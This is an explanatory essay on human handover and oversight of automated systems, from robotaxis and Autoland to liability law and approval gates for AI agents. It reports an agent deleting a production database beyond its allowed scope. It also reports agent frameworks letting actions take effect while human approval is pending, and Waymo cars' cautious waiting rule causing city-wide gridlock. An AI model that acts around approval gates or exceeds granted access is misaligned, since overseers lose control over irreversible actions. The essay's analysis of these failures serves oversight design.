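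Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to workers in the United States and 250 to those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, sending images to a worker abroad and getting a command back would take half a second, not counting the worker's reaction time. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 7 metres in that time. This delay would seriously handicap somebody trying to steer around a pedestrian, but it hardly matters for a stopped car that needs to know which lane is open.

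These figures cover only the connection. The car also has to wait for a free worker, who then has to make sense of the scene from the images, so the full delay may be many times longer. The remote worker has much the same problem as the driver looking up from an email, made harder by never having been on that road.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and the company reported having roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% (15 × 2%) and 80% (20 × 4%) of the time. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If its cars needed help even 2% of the time, those assistants would be busy 86% of the time, so Waymo's cars presumably need help less often than Cruise's did, or each request takes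 less time.

Averages like these hold only if the cars need help at different times. One assistant can look after dozens of cars because a double-parked van on one street is unrelated to a fallen branch on another. That is no longer possible when a problem affects the whole city at once.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 customers at the peak. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets, some for long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

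In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says it designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. These requests spiked during the power cut, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

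Suppose 35 assistants are available and each answer takes 20 seconds, so together they can handle 105 requests a minute. If 300 cars send requests in the same minute, the last one waits almost three minutes. Cars that already have an answer may soon reach another dark junction and rejoin the queue. Other drivers have to go around the waiting cars, which slows everyone and makes the junctions harder for the next car to assess.

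Each car's behaviour made sense by itself. When it was unsure, it stopped and waited for a person instead of guessing, and it took silence as a refusal. That rule is cautious for a single car at a single junction, but when hundreds of cars followed it, the waiting harmed people who had no part in the exchange, including bus passengers and anyone who needed an ambulance.

Waymo could hire more assistants, but it would need a great many to cover an event that might happen once in several years. It chose mainly to reduce the number of questions from the cars. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This transfers authority from the assistants to the software, which seems reasonable for a situation the cars had already handled thousands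 of times. However, the checks may also have prevented some mistakes that don't show up in Waymo's figure for successful crossings.

Another option would be to change what a car does while it waits. If the expected queue is three minutes, the car could pull into a side street before requesting help, provided it can do so safely, much as Friday delayed a meeting to give its user more time. The car would need an estimate of the queue time and a place to stop before it reached the junction.

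### An aircraft has to land first

A car can reach its minimal-risk condition in a few seconds by stopping, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. If the pilot collapses, the nearest runway may be half an hour away, and something has to fly the aircraft there. The aircraft's fallback therefore has to do more than the autopilot was doing before the emergency, whereas a car's fallback usually does less than its normal driving system.

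Garmin, which makes aircraft instruments, developed Autoland for this purpose, and the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified it in 2020. It is meant for small aircraft, many of which fly with a single pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or if the cabin loses pressure, which can leave a pilot confused and then unconscious within minutes from lack of oxygen.

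Autoland then works through the rest of the flight:

1. It chooses an airport by comparing distance, fuel, weather, terrain and the length and direction of the runways.
2. It transmits an emergency code and uses a recorded voice to tell air traffic control and nearby pilots where it is going.
3. It flies to the airport and descends along a satellite-guided approach, setting the engine power, flaps and landing gear.
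4. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

Cockpit screens show the passengers what is happening. A pilot who recovers can switch Autoland off and resume flying. Autoland cannot negotiate with air traffic control as a pilot would, so controllers have to keep other aircraft out of its way. A car making an emergency stop also affects other people, but it can't give them half an hour's warning.

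Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system first handled a real emergency from start to finish on 20 December 2025, the day of the San Francisco power cut. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, when the cabin lost pressure. Autoland took over, announced on the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely at its destination.

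Early news reports repeated that the pilot was incapacitated, but the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. Autoland had started automatically when the cabin pressure fell too low. It had detected a real emergency but wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. Taking over needlessly is probably a better mistake than failing to take over when the pilot is unconscious, because a conscious pilot can cancel the takeover.

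The pilots chose to leave Autoland on. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also said the crew could not use only some of Autoland's emergency functions and do the rest themselves. They monitored the system and tried to talk to air traffic control while it flew. Unlike the copilots of flight 447, they never had to take control of an aircraft they didn't understand, and they could still have switched Autoland off at any point before landing.

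## Who is legally responsible during a handover

Suppose the driver at the roadworks, who could have taken the wheel at any point, sleeps through the alarm, and the car hits a road worker. Whether the driver is responsible depends on the country and on what the court has to decide. Britain's new law deals with criminal offences, Germany's rules cover the driver's duties and compensation, and the best-known American case is about how much a manufacturer must pay.

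### Britain: immunity until time runs out

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the sleeping driver would be a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in a position to control the car while an authorised self-driving feature is driving it. A feature qualifies only if nobody has to watch the car or the road, ready to step in immediately, which rules out Level 2 systems.

The user-in-charge commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. If the car jumps a red light, the government can suspend its authorisation. A designated company is responsible for keeping the car up to standard. This immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user may still be breaking the law.

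The immunity can end after a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. Ministers must set requirements aimed at making the transition period that follows long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but the Act doesn't fix its length in seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during this period, give a second alert when it ends, and deal safely with a user who still hasn't responded.

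If the period at the roadworks were ten seconds, the driver's position would depend on when and why the offence happened:

| Offence | Is the driver immune? |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds after the alarm, while the car is driving | Yes |
| 15 seconds after the alarm, because the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response | Yes |
| 15 seconds after the alarm, although the car dealt with it as required | No |
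| Just after the driver takes over, because of something the car did earlier | Yes, unless careless driving after the takeover contributed |

The rule in the last row protects a driver who wakes up half a second before the collision and grabs the wheel too late to prevent it. In the third row, the car might stop correctly in its lane and cause a pile-up that an alert driver could have avoided. Losing immunity in that case doesn't make the driver guilty. The Act treats the user as a driver but attributes to them only their own conduct, which here was sleeping, and not the car's manoeuvres.

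A driver who claims immunity must normally prove that the transition period had not ended. If the period had ended, the driver needs only enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car mishandled the situation, and the prosecution must then disprove this beyond reasonable doubt. This seems fair, because the best evidence is likely to be in the car's data.

But British drivers don't have this protection yet. The sections on transition demands and immunity were still not in force in June 2026, and the government aims to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. These parts have started or have a date:

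- Since 1 January 2026, the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, as Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* explains.
- Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.
- Restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving begin on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

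Compensation for the road worker is a separate matter. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay for accidents caused by a car that is driving itself, if the car is on an official list. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes how the government reviews cars for that list.

### Germany: no culpable delay

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act (Haufe edition), which is already in force, the driver is whoever switches on the automation and uses it to control the car, even while the car steers itself. Drivers may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to respond. They must take over *unverzüglich*, or without undue delay, when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer operate as intended. A driver who falls asleep has probably broken the duty to stay alert, even if the system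 has not yet requested a takeover.

The law doesn't set a number of seconds within which the driver must respond. According to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, the driver must respond without culpable hesitation, and what counts as culpable hesitation depends on the individual case. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expected that courts would have to decide when drivers should realise for themselves that the automation can no longer cope.

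A flexible standard suits the wide variation in takeover times. A court might excuse a driver who needed six seconds to put down a magazine and understand the road, but probably not one who ignored the alarm for twenty. But drivers can't know in advance how long they have. Under the British scheme, a driver who responds slowly will remain immune until the transition period ends, whereas a German driver's duty begins with the alarm.

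The road worker doesn't have to wait for a court to settle this. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the car's keeper is liable even without having done anything wrong. The keeper is usually the owner. A fault in the automation is generally no excuse. The driver is also liable unless they can show that they took proper care. The worker can claim directly from the car's insurer.

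The car must also record when the automation was on and when it requested a takeover, which helps distinguish a driver who responded late from a faulty system. The research service thinks the harder problem is how insurers and manufacturers should divide the costs. In May 2026 the Bundesrat approved a further amendment, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The government's draft replaced the phrase "highly or fully automated" with "automated".

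### The United States: a driver who should have been watching

Most American cases so far concern Level 2 systems, where the driver should watch the road even when no alarm sounds. The sleeping driver would therefore be at fault before the car reached the roadworks, but a jury could put part of the blame on the manufacturer.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

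In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down what Tesla was ordered to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |

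The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the company's bill. Tesla had blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them watching the road.

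Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July the Chamber urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want it overturned, or at least the punitive damages reduced to three times the compensatory damages. The division of fault is therefore not final, and another jury might divide it differently.

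### Less than a second before impact

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Judging by the takeover experiments, a driver who looked up only when Autopilot stopped would usually have reacted too late.

But these drivers should have looked up earlier. Where there was video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver tried to avoid the collision between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had detected hands on the wheel in all eleven. Nine of these drivers received no visual or audible alert about their attention until the last minute before impact, if at all. They may have satisfied the car's checks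 without watching the road.

The figure shows why it can be misleading to ask only who had control at the moment of impact. It doesn't show that Tesla was trying to shift the blame, because NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged so late. NHTSA's crash-reporting order accounts for late disengagements by covering crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The British protection for last-moment takeovers would also help, but it won't cover Level 2 drivers.

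NHTSA later reviewed 956 reported Autopilot crashes and excluded many because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash.

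In another 55 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it. A firm enough push on the wheel cancelled this assistance but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Forty-three of these cars crashed within five seconds. The four-state handover was meant to prevent this mode confusion. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused steering assistance while the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it. Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers.

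### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can end up protecting an automated system much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for events they had little control over, and the technology keeps its good reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, whose pilots received much of the blame although the automation had left them in a situation they were poorly prepared for.

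Supporters of supervision duties can reply that the threat of blame keeps people attentive. If the law excused Level 2 drivers whenever the car was steering, more of them might use their phones.

McGee's case partly supports this reply. He would have had time to brake if he had been watching the road, and nothing about Autopilot forced him to look for his phone. He had much more control than the pilots of flight 447, and the jury didn't let Tesla avoid liability by blaming him. The driver's role is even clearer in a fatal Texas crash where a Tesla hit a house. The NTSB found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

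Elish's argument fits the accidental overrides better. Those drivers took control without knowing it, and some had only a few seconds to find out. An attentive driver might have noticed the car drifting, but the design made the mistake easy to make and hard to detect.

The Tempe crash supports both sides. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, despite its system's braking delay. The operator, who had been streaming a show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted over the crash.

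Supervising the car was her paid job as well as her duty, but that did not keep her attentive. The same duty did not keep the drivers in the crashes NHTSA investigated attentive either, even though their cars checked for their hands on the wheel. These cases can't show how often supervision works, because investigators don't examine trips where the driver looked up in time, but they are reason enough for a manufacturer not to rely on the duty alone. The manufacturer decides how the car checks attention and how it gives up control, so it makes sense for it to share responsibility when those choices contribute to a crash.

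### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts some of this responsibility on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or the safety of water supplies. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and intervene or use a stop button or something similar to bring it to a halt in a safe state.

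Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but it sets no test of whether they catch the system's mistakes. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to overcome it, including when people approve an AI agent's actions. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That could help prevent moral crumple zones, because it makes the organisation responsible for giving overseers the means to do the job.

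Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 won't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the European Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. An agent that clears out old test data probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it either.

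Even for the systems it covers, Article 14 sets no response time and no general rule for what a system should do if its operator doesn't answer. Suppose an AI system that manages a city's water network asks the night operator whether to close a valve. The operator must have a way to stop the system. As part of its general duty to manage risks, the provider may have to decide how long the system waits for an answer and what it does with the valve if none comes. The provider also has to work out what a safe state is, since shutting everything down could leave a hospital without water.

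Article 14 determines what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If one of them doesn't answer, the match cannot be used. For most other high-risk systems, the designer still has to choose what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond.

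## How approval steps work in AI agents

When the law lets designers choose what happens if a reviewer doesn't respond, they set this in the approval gate's code. The code has to store the agent's request, send it to the right person, hold the action while waiting for an answer, and check that the answer still applies when it arrives. However, tests in 2026 showed that pausing one action could leave others running.

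### From proposal to deletion

Suppose the agent that is clearing out old test data reaches a database called orders_test at 12:00, and the engineer returns from lunch at 13:00. A careful gate would handle the request like this:

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Proposed action | The agent identifies the database and previews what the deletion would remove |
| 12:00 | Risk check | A fixed rule determines that the deletion needs approval |
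| 12:00 | Saved state | The gate stores the exact request, the agent's reasons and its progress so far |
| 12:00 | Notice | The engineer gets a message with a link to the request |
| 12:00 to 13:00 | Pause | The deletion waits |
| 13:00 | Decision | The engineer approves, and the gate records who answered and when |
| 13:00 | Recheck | The gate compares the database with the saved description |
| 13:01 | Execution | The gate lets the deletion run once, and the agent checks the result |

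In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business system with 85 tools that follows most of these steps. An agent can refer to an item in ordinary words, such as "downtown branch", and the tool returns a list if it finds several matches. This would be useful before a deletion, since a company may have several databases with similar names.

The system then scores the risk. Each tool starts at 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). The system adds a point if the action is irreversible, adds another if it affects more than ten items, and subtracts one if it affects a single item. A total of 2 or more requires approval. Deleting orders_test is irreversible but affects a single item, because the database counts as one however many records it holds. If the designer had rated the deletion tool as medium, the score would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the deletion would run without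 approval unless the designer had separately marked the tool as always requiring it.

The gate should save the request before it notifies anyone. If it sent the message first and then crashed, the engineer might approve a request that no longer existed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for developers, recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences along with the action. The engineer can then base the decision on more than a database name.

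In the last step, the tool needs to recognise a repeated request. An agent that loses its connection may get no confirmation that the deletion went through, so it tries again. Pan and Hou's tools give each request an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent retries. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the earlier result instead of acting twice. This prevents harm when the request is a payment, though a repeated deletion might be harmless anyway.

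### Approving a command, a tool or a plan

How often the engineer has to answer depends on how much each approval covers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products, 59 research papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products request approval while the agent is running, and they do so at different levels:

| Approval covers | What the engineer might see | Example | Main weakness |
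|---|---|---|---|
| One command | The exact text of the delete command | Claude Code | One task can produce dozens of prompts |
| One use of a tool | "Delete database: orders_test" | ChatGPT Actions | The prompt may leave out the details |
| A plan | "Find unused test databases, back them up, delete them" | Devin | The engineer approves before the agent has looked |
| A session | "Allow deletions until the session ends" | Copilot CLI | Nobody reviews the later actions |

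By default, agents usually ask the engineer to approve each command. This gives the engineer the most control but often the least explanation, because the prompt is typically just the raw command on a single line.

A plan is easier to read than a series of individual actions and takes only one decision. But an engineer who agrees at 11:00 to delete unused test databases has approved a rule, and the agent decides at 12:00 whether orders_test counts as unused. The engineer learns only after the deletion that the database had recent entries, which might have changed their mind. Devin, a programming agent, partly solves this by asking for approval of both the plan and the finished code changes. An agent that manages databases could likewise ask for approval of the plan and again before each deletion.

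Many products let users reduce prompts by choosing "always allow". Each click widens the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems that supported narrowing them again. AWS advises limiting standing permissions to a particular command or resource and making them revocable. By that standard, the engineer could give the agent standing permission to delete temporary files in one folder, but not to delete any file it can access.

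The other common method is a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can act without asking. Anthropic reported that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. It is safe only if the sandbox contains nothing important, because approval steps can't stop an action that never triggers a prompt. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work.

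Wang and colleagues take the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that human participation works better than the automated alternatives. But the numbers measure what companies sell, and companies have other reasons to use prompts, which are easy to build and put part of the responsibility on the user.

### Four timeout defaults

If the engineer hasn't answered after 30 minutes, the gate can do one of four things:

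| Timeout default | What happens to orders_test | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It survives, and the agent reports that it could not finish | A wrong action would do more harm than no action |
| Run | The agent deletes it at 12:30 | The action is easy to reverse and delay does harm |
| Escalate | A second engineer gets the request at 12:30 | Somebody else knows enough to decide |
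| Wait indefinitely | It survives, and the request is still open at 13:00 | Nothing else depends on the answer |

AWS recommends escalating or falling back to a safe option, usually blocking the action. It lists approval steps with no time limit as a common mistake because the agent can stall forever. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, another developer guide, describes waits that can last for months, but its sample expense claim expires after seven days. A separate example sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates to a manager after 24.

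Those periods suit an expense claim but would be far too long if the disk were going to fill up at 12:45 and stop the company's shop from taking orders. Refusing the deletion would then do harm too, and the best time limit depends on how much harm waiting does and how bad the default is, as in the waiting rule described earlier.

If the action runs when nobody responds in time, approval becomes a veto, which is hard to justify for a deletion without a backup. Escalating the request avoids treating silence as an answer, but the second engineer may never have heard of orders_test. A manager who receives the request only because someone else is away may approve it to clear the queue.

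### Blocking and non-blocking approval

With blocking approval, the agent does nothing else until someone answers its request. This is the simplest design, but the agent's session can end before the answer comes. On one AWS service, an agent that blocks while it waits may stop responding to automatic checks that it is still running, and the service then ends its session after 15 minutes. AWS therefore tells developers to run the wait separately from the part of the program that answers these checks.

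Non-blocking approval lets the agent carry on with other work. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and later gets a message about whether to resume. In one of Cloudflare's designs, the program restarts from the beginning once the person approves. It reads the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating those calls, then makes the approved call and continues.

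The drawback is that the agent may change the thing it has asked about. While the request to delete orders_test is pending, the agent might start another task and copy last month's orders into that database. Even if it only reads the database, it may base a later plan on data that will be deleted by 13:01.

### When an approval is out of date

Other people can also change the database while a request awaits approval. Suppose a colleague loads a customer's real orders into orders_test at 12:30 to investigate a complaint. At 13:00 the engineer reads the description saved at noon, remembers the database as containing nothing worth keeping, and approves the deletion.

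Pan and Hou's system resumes with exactly the parameters it saved, so the agent can't swap in a different database after the approval. But this doesn't prevent changes to the database itself. The contents of orders_test changed between 12:00 and 13:00, even though its name stayed the same.

The gate could guard against this by saving the number of entries and the time of the last change, then comparing them with the current values just before the deletion. If either had changed, it would request approval again. It would also have to lock the database from the comparison until the deletion was complete, so that a colleague couldn't add an entry in between. Pan and Hou's tools can also check the result afterwards, which is useful when a repair ticket is wrongly addressed but too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

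An approval gate should recheck only the facts on which the approval depended, such as whether any live application still uses a database. A busy database changes every second, so a gate that required new approval after every change would never let the agent act. The designer has to identify the relevant facts before the approval request goes out.

### Actions that run during the pause

A recheck is no use if the agent acts before anyone has decided. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents, against four conditions for a real stop:

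| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approval pause | No gated action takes effect before the decision |
| Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect |
| Resumption | Each action takes effect at most once |
| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing more takes effect once the caller learns that the run has stopped |

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer reverse it, for example when an email leaves the server. The frameworks don't formally guarantee that they meet these conditions, but Khan argues that their names and documentation lead developers to expect it.

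The tests used small programs with no AI model, so that nothing random could affect the result. Each tool logged its action the moment the action took effect. Khan decided before the tests what would count as a failure.

| Framework | Action ran beside a paused one | Earlier action ran twice after resuming | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
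| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before execution | Not tested | Yes | No, but only because it reported the timeout after the action had finished |

All five frameworks with an approval gate before execution failed in the same way. If an agent asks to delete the database orders_test and, in the same step, emails the testers that their data is gone, the framework pauses the deletion but sends the email. If the engineer then refuses the deletion, the testers have been told that data they still have is gone. CrewAI has no such gate because it requests feedback only after a tool has run.

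The engineer could not stop the second action by answering faster, because it takes effect before the framework returns control to any program that could pass on the answer. In one demonstration, a web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection, which was itself faster than most people could manage.

Khan also tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to see which actions ran without waiting for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request did. None of the 331 actions in later steps on parallel branches did, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on the same branch. Developers can therefore make irreversible actions wait by placing them after the approval request.

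The other failures have different causes. LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that sends an email and then requests approval will send the email twice. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by recording completed work. Cancellation fails mostly when a tool runs in a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt. The OpenAI Agents SDK deals with part of the timeout problem by rejecting time limits on tools it can't stop.

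### How often the fault occurs

A fault in a framework matters only if agents trigger it. Khan gave four AI models three tasks that had produced the risky pattern in earlier trials, and ran each model 300 times with LangGraph:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

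Whenever a model issued the risky call together with a harmless one, the risky action went through, because the test program put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on a parallel branch. The figure of 215 therefore mainly measures how often models issue such calls together. If a developer attached the approval to the risky action itself, and only a lookup ran beside it, no harmful action would run without approval.

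Ordinary benchmark tasks rarely exposed the fault. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through shop and airline customer-service episodes from the benchmark τ-bench. The models proposed a consequential change, such as a refund, in 71 turns, and never issued a harmless lookup in the same turn. GPT-4o issued two or more changes at once in 9 of the 52 turns where it proposed any, and Claude never did. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time.

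Some tasks encourage parallel changes. When Khan asked GPT-4o to do two independent things, such as release software and announce it, the model issued both actions together in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual, since the reference solutions for 60 of 165 τ-bench tasks contain at least two changes. Khan collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action taking effect while a person was deciding. This may seldom happen, or users may not have noticed it.

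The fault is probably uncommon in everyday use, but mainly because of how the models tend to behave. A company that switched to a newer model could lose that protection without changing its own code.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must consult before it acts:

1. The tool submits the action, with a label that stays the same if the agent retries.
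2. If the run has been cancelled, or the same action has already gone ahead or been rejected, SoundGate refuses it.
3. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until somebody decides.
4. The tool acts only when it receives a release.

The framework may still start the email during the pause, but if the developer has marked it as needing approval, SoundGate holds it. Lookups and calculations continue as before. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action took effect during a pause. In 20 simulated shopping sessions with immediate approval, all 20 changes went through, typically with a delay of about a millisecond each.

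SoundGate can also enforce a time limit. A timer sends a rejection when the limit expires, and an approval that arrives afterwards has no effect. If the request to delete orders_test expired at 12:30, an engineer who clicked "approve" at 13:00 would not delete anything, and the agent would have to make a new request with a current description of the database.

The repair depends on complete mediation, which means that every action with an outside effect has to pass through the gate. One forgotten tool breaks the guarantee without warning. Khan's stricter version uses the operating system to block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of sending the email. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

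If SoundGate stops working, the tools must not act, so one broken program can halt all the agent's actions on the outside world. SoundGate also doesn't check whether the database has changed since the request. Khan deliberately left that check out of the four conditions, so the developer has to add it.

### A safe stop for software

A car reaches its minimal-risk condition when it stands still in the safest place available. Stopping a program is easier than stopping a car, but it may not make anything safe. IdeaHorizon (2026), in *Research-Native by Construction*, describes a platform for long scientific projects and notes that killing a run does not undo what it has already done. A better test for software is whether any action is half finished, whether other people can keep working, and whether somebody can find out what happened and fix it.

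IdeaHorizon's platform saves a checkpoint of the agent's progress at every turn, so that the agent can resume after a crash. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo the agent's changes to other systems. If the agent deletes the orders_test database at 13:01 and somebody restores its 13:00 checkpoint, its records will still list the deleted database.

To undo the deletion, the engineer needs a backup stored where the agent can't delete it too. Restoring a backup from 12:00 would still lose everything added between then and the deletion at 13:01, including the customer's orders, unless the system also kept a log of the changes.

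An agent can offset an action it can't undo if a suitable compensating action exists. A refund compensates for a wrong payment, but a correction only partly compensates for a wrong email, because people will already have read the original. Khan discusses two systems, Atomix and SagaLLM, that build compensation into an agent's work. If an action can wait, Atomix also delays it until it is safe to make final.

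For the database, a staged change would probably be best. The agent could take orders_test offline for a week before asking to delete it. Anyone who still needed the data would notice during that week, while restoring access would take only a minute. The colleague with the customer's orders could then object without seeing the approval request.

Pan and Hou measured how well some of these ideas work together. They gave the same AI model 50 business tasks, first with conventional tools and then with their own, which resolve vague descriptions, can preview changes and suggest what to do after an error:

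| | Conventional tools | Pan and Hou's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors the agent recovered from | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average delay | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |

The agent recovered far more often, but "recovery" here means correcting failed calls, not reversing successful ones. The tools also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much the previews contributed. Of the 85 tools in the production system, 25 offer a preview, 13 check the result afterwards and only 5 have the full set of steps, including structured help with recovery.

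### When stopping halfway is worse

Suppose the agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one, and has to switch over ten servers that each record ten orders a minute. It has switched four of them when the next command triggers an approval prompt, and the engineer has just gone to lunch. An hour later, 2,400 orders are only in the new database and 3,600 are only in the old one. Customers can't find their orders, and somebody will have to merge the two sets by hand.

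Here the pause causes the damage, because a timeout that refuses the next command leaves four servers switched and six not. The agent should either finish the other six or switch the four back. Approving each command separately suits this job poorly because it can stop the agent partway through. The engineer should approve the whole switch before the first server moves, and the agent should then complete it without further prompts unless something goes wrong.

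Payments raise a similar problem. A shop often reserves the money on a customer's card and collects it later. SoundGate treats these as two separate actions, so if a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the customer's money stays reserved. Khan suggests attaching the approval to the step that can't be reversed, which is usually the collection. The designer also needs a step that releases the reservation if the person rejects the collection.

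A person may also press "stop" halfway through because the agent is doing something wrong. Freezing the agent would leave the servers split, but letting it decide how to recover would give more authority to the program that has just failed. A small separate program would be safer, switching the four servers back by following steps written and tested before the move began.

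## Whether people catch dangerous actions at approval prompts

Even if a gate holds every risky action for approval, the deletion of orders_test still goes ahead if the engineer clicks "approve" without reading. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested how often people refuse a dangerous command from its programming agent, Claude Code, most people approved it.

### One dangerous command per session

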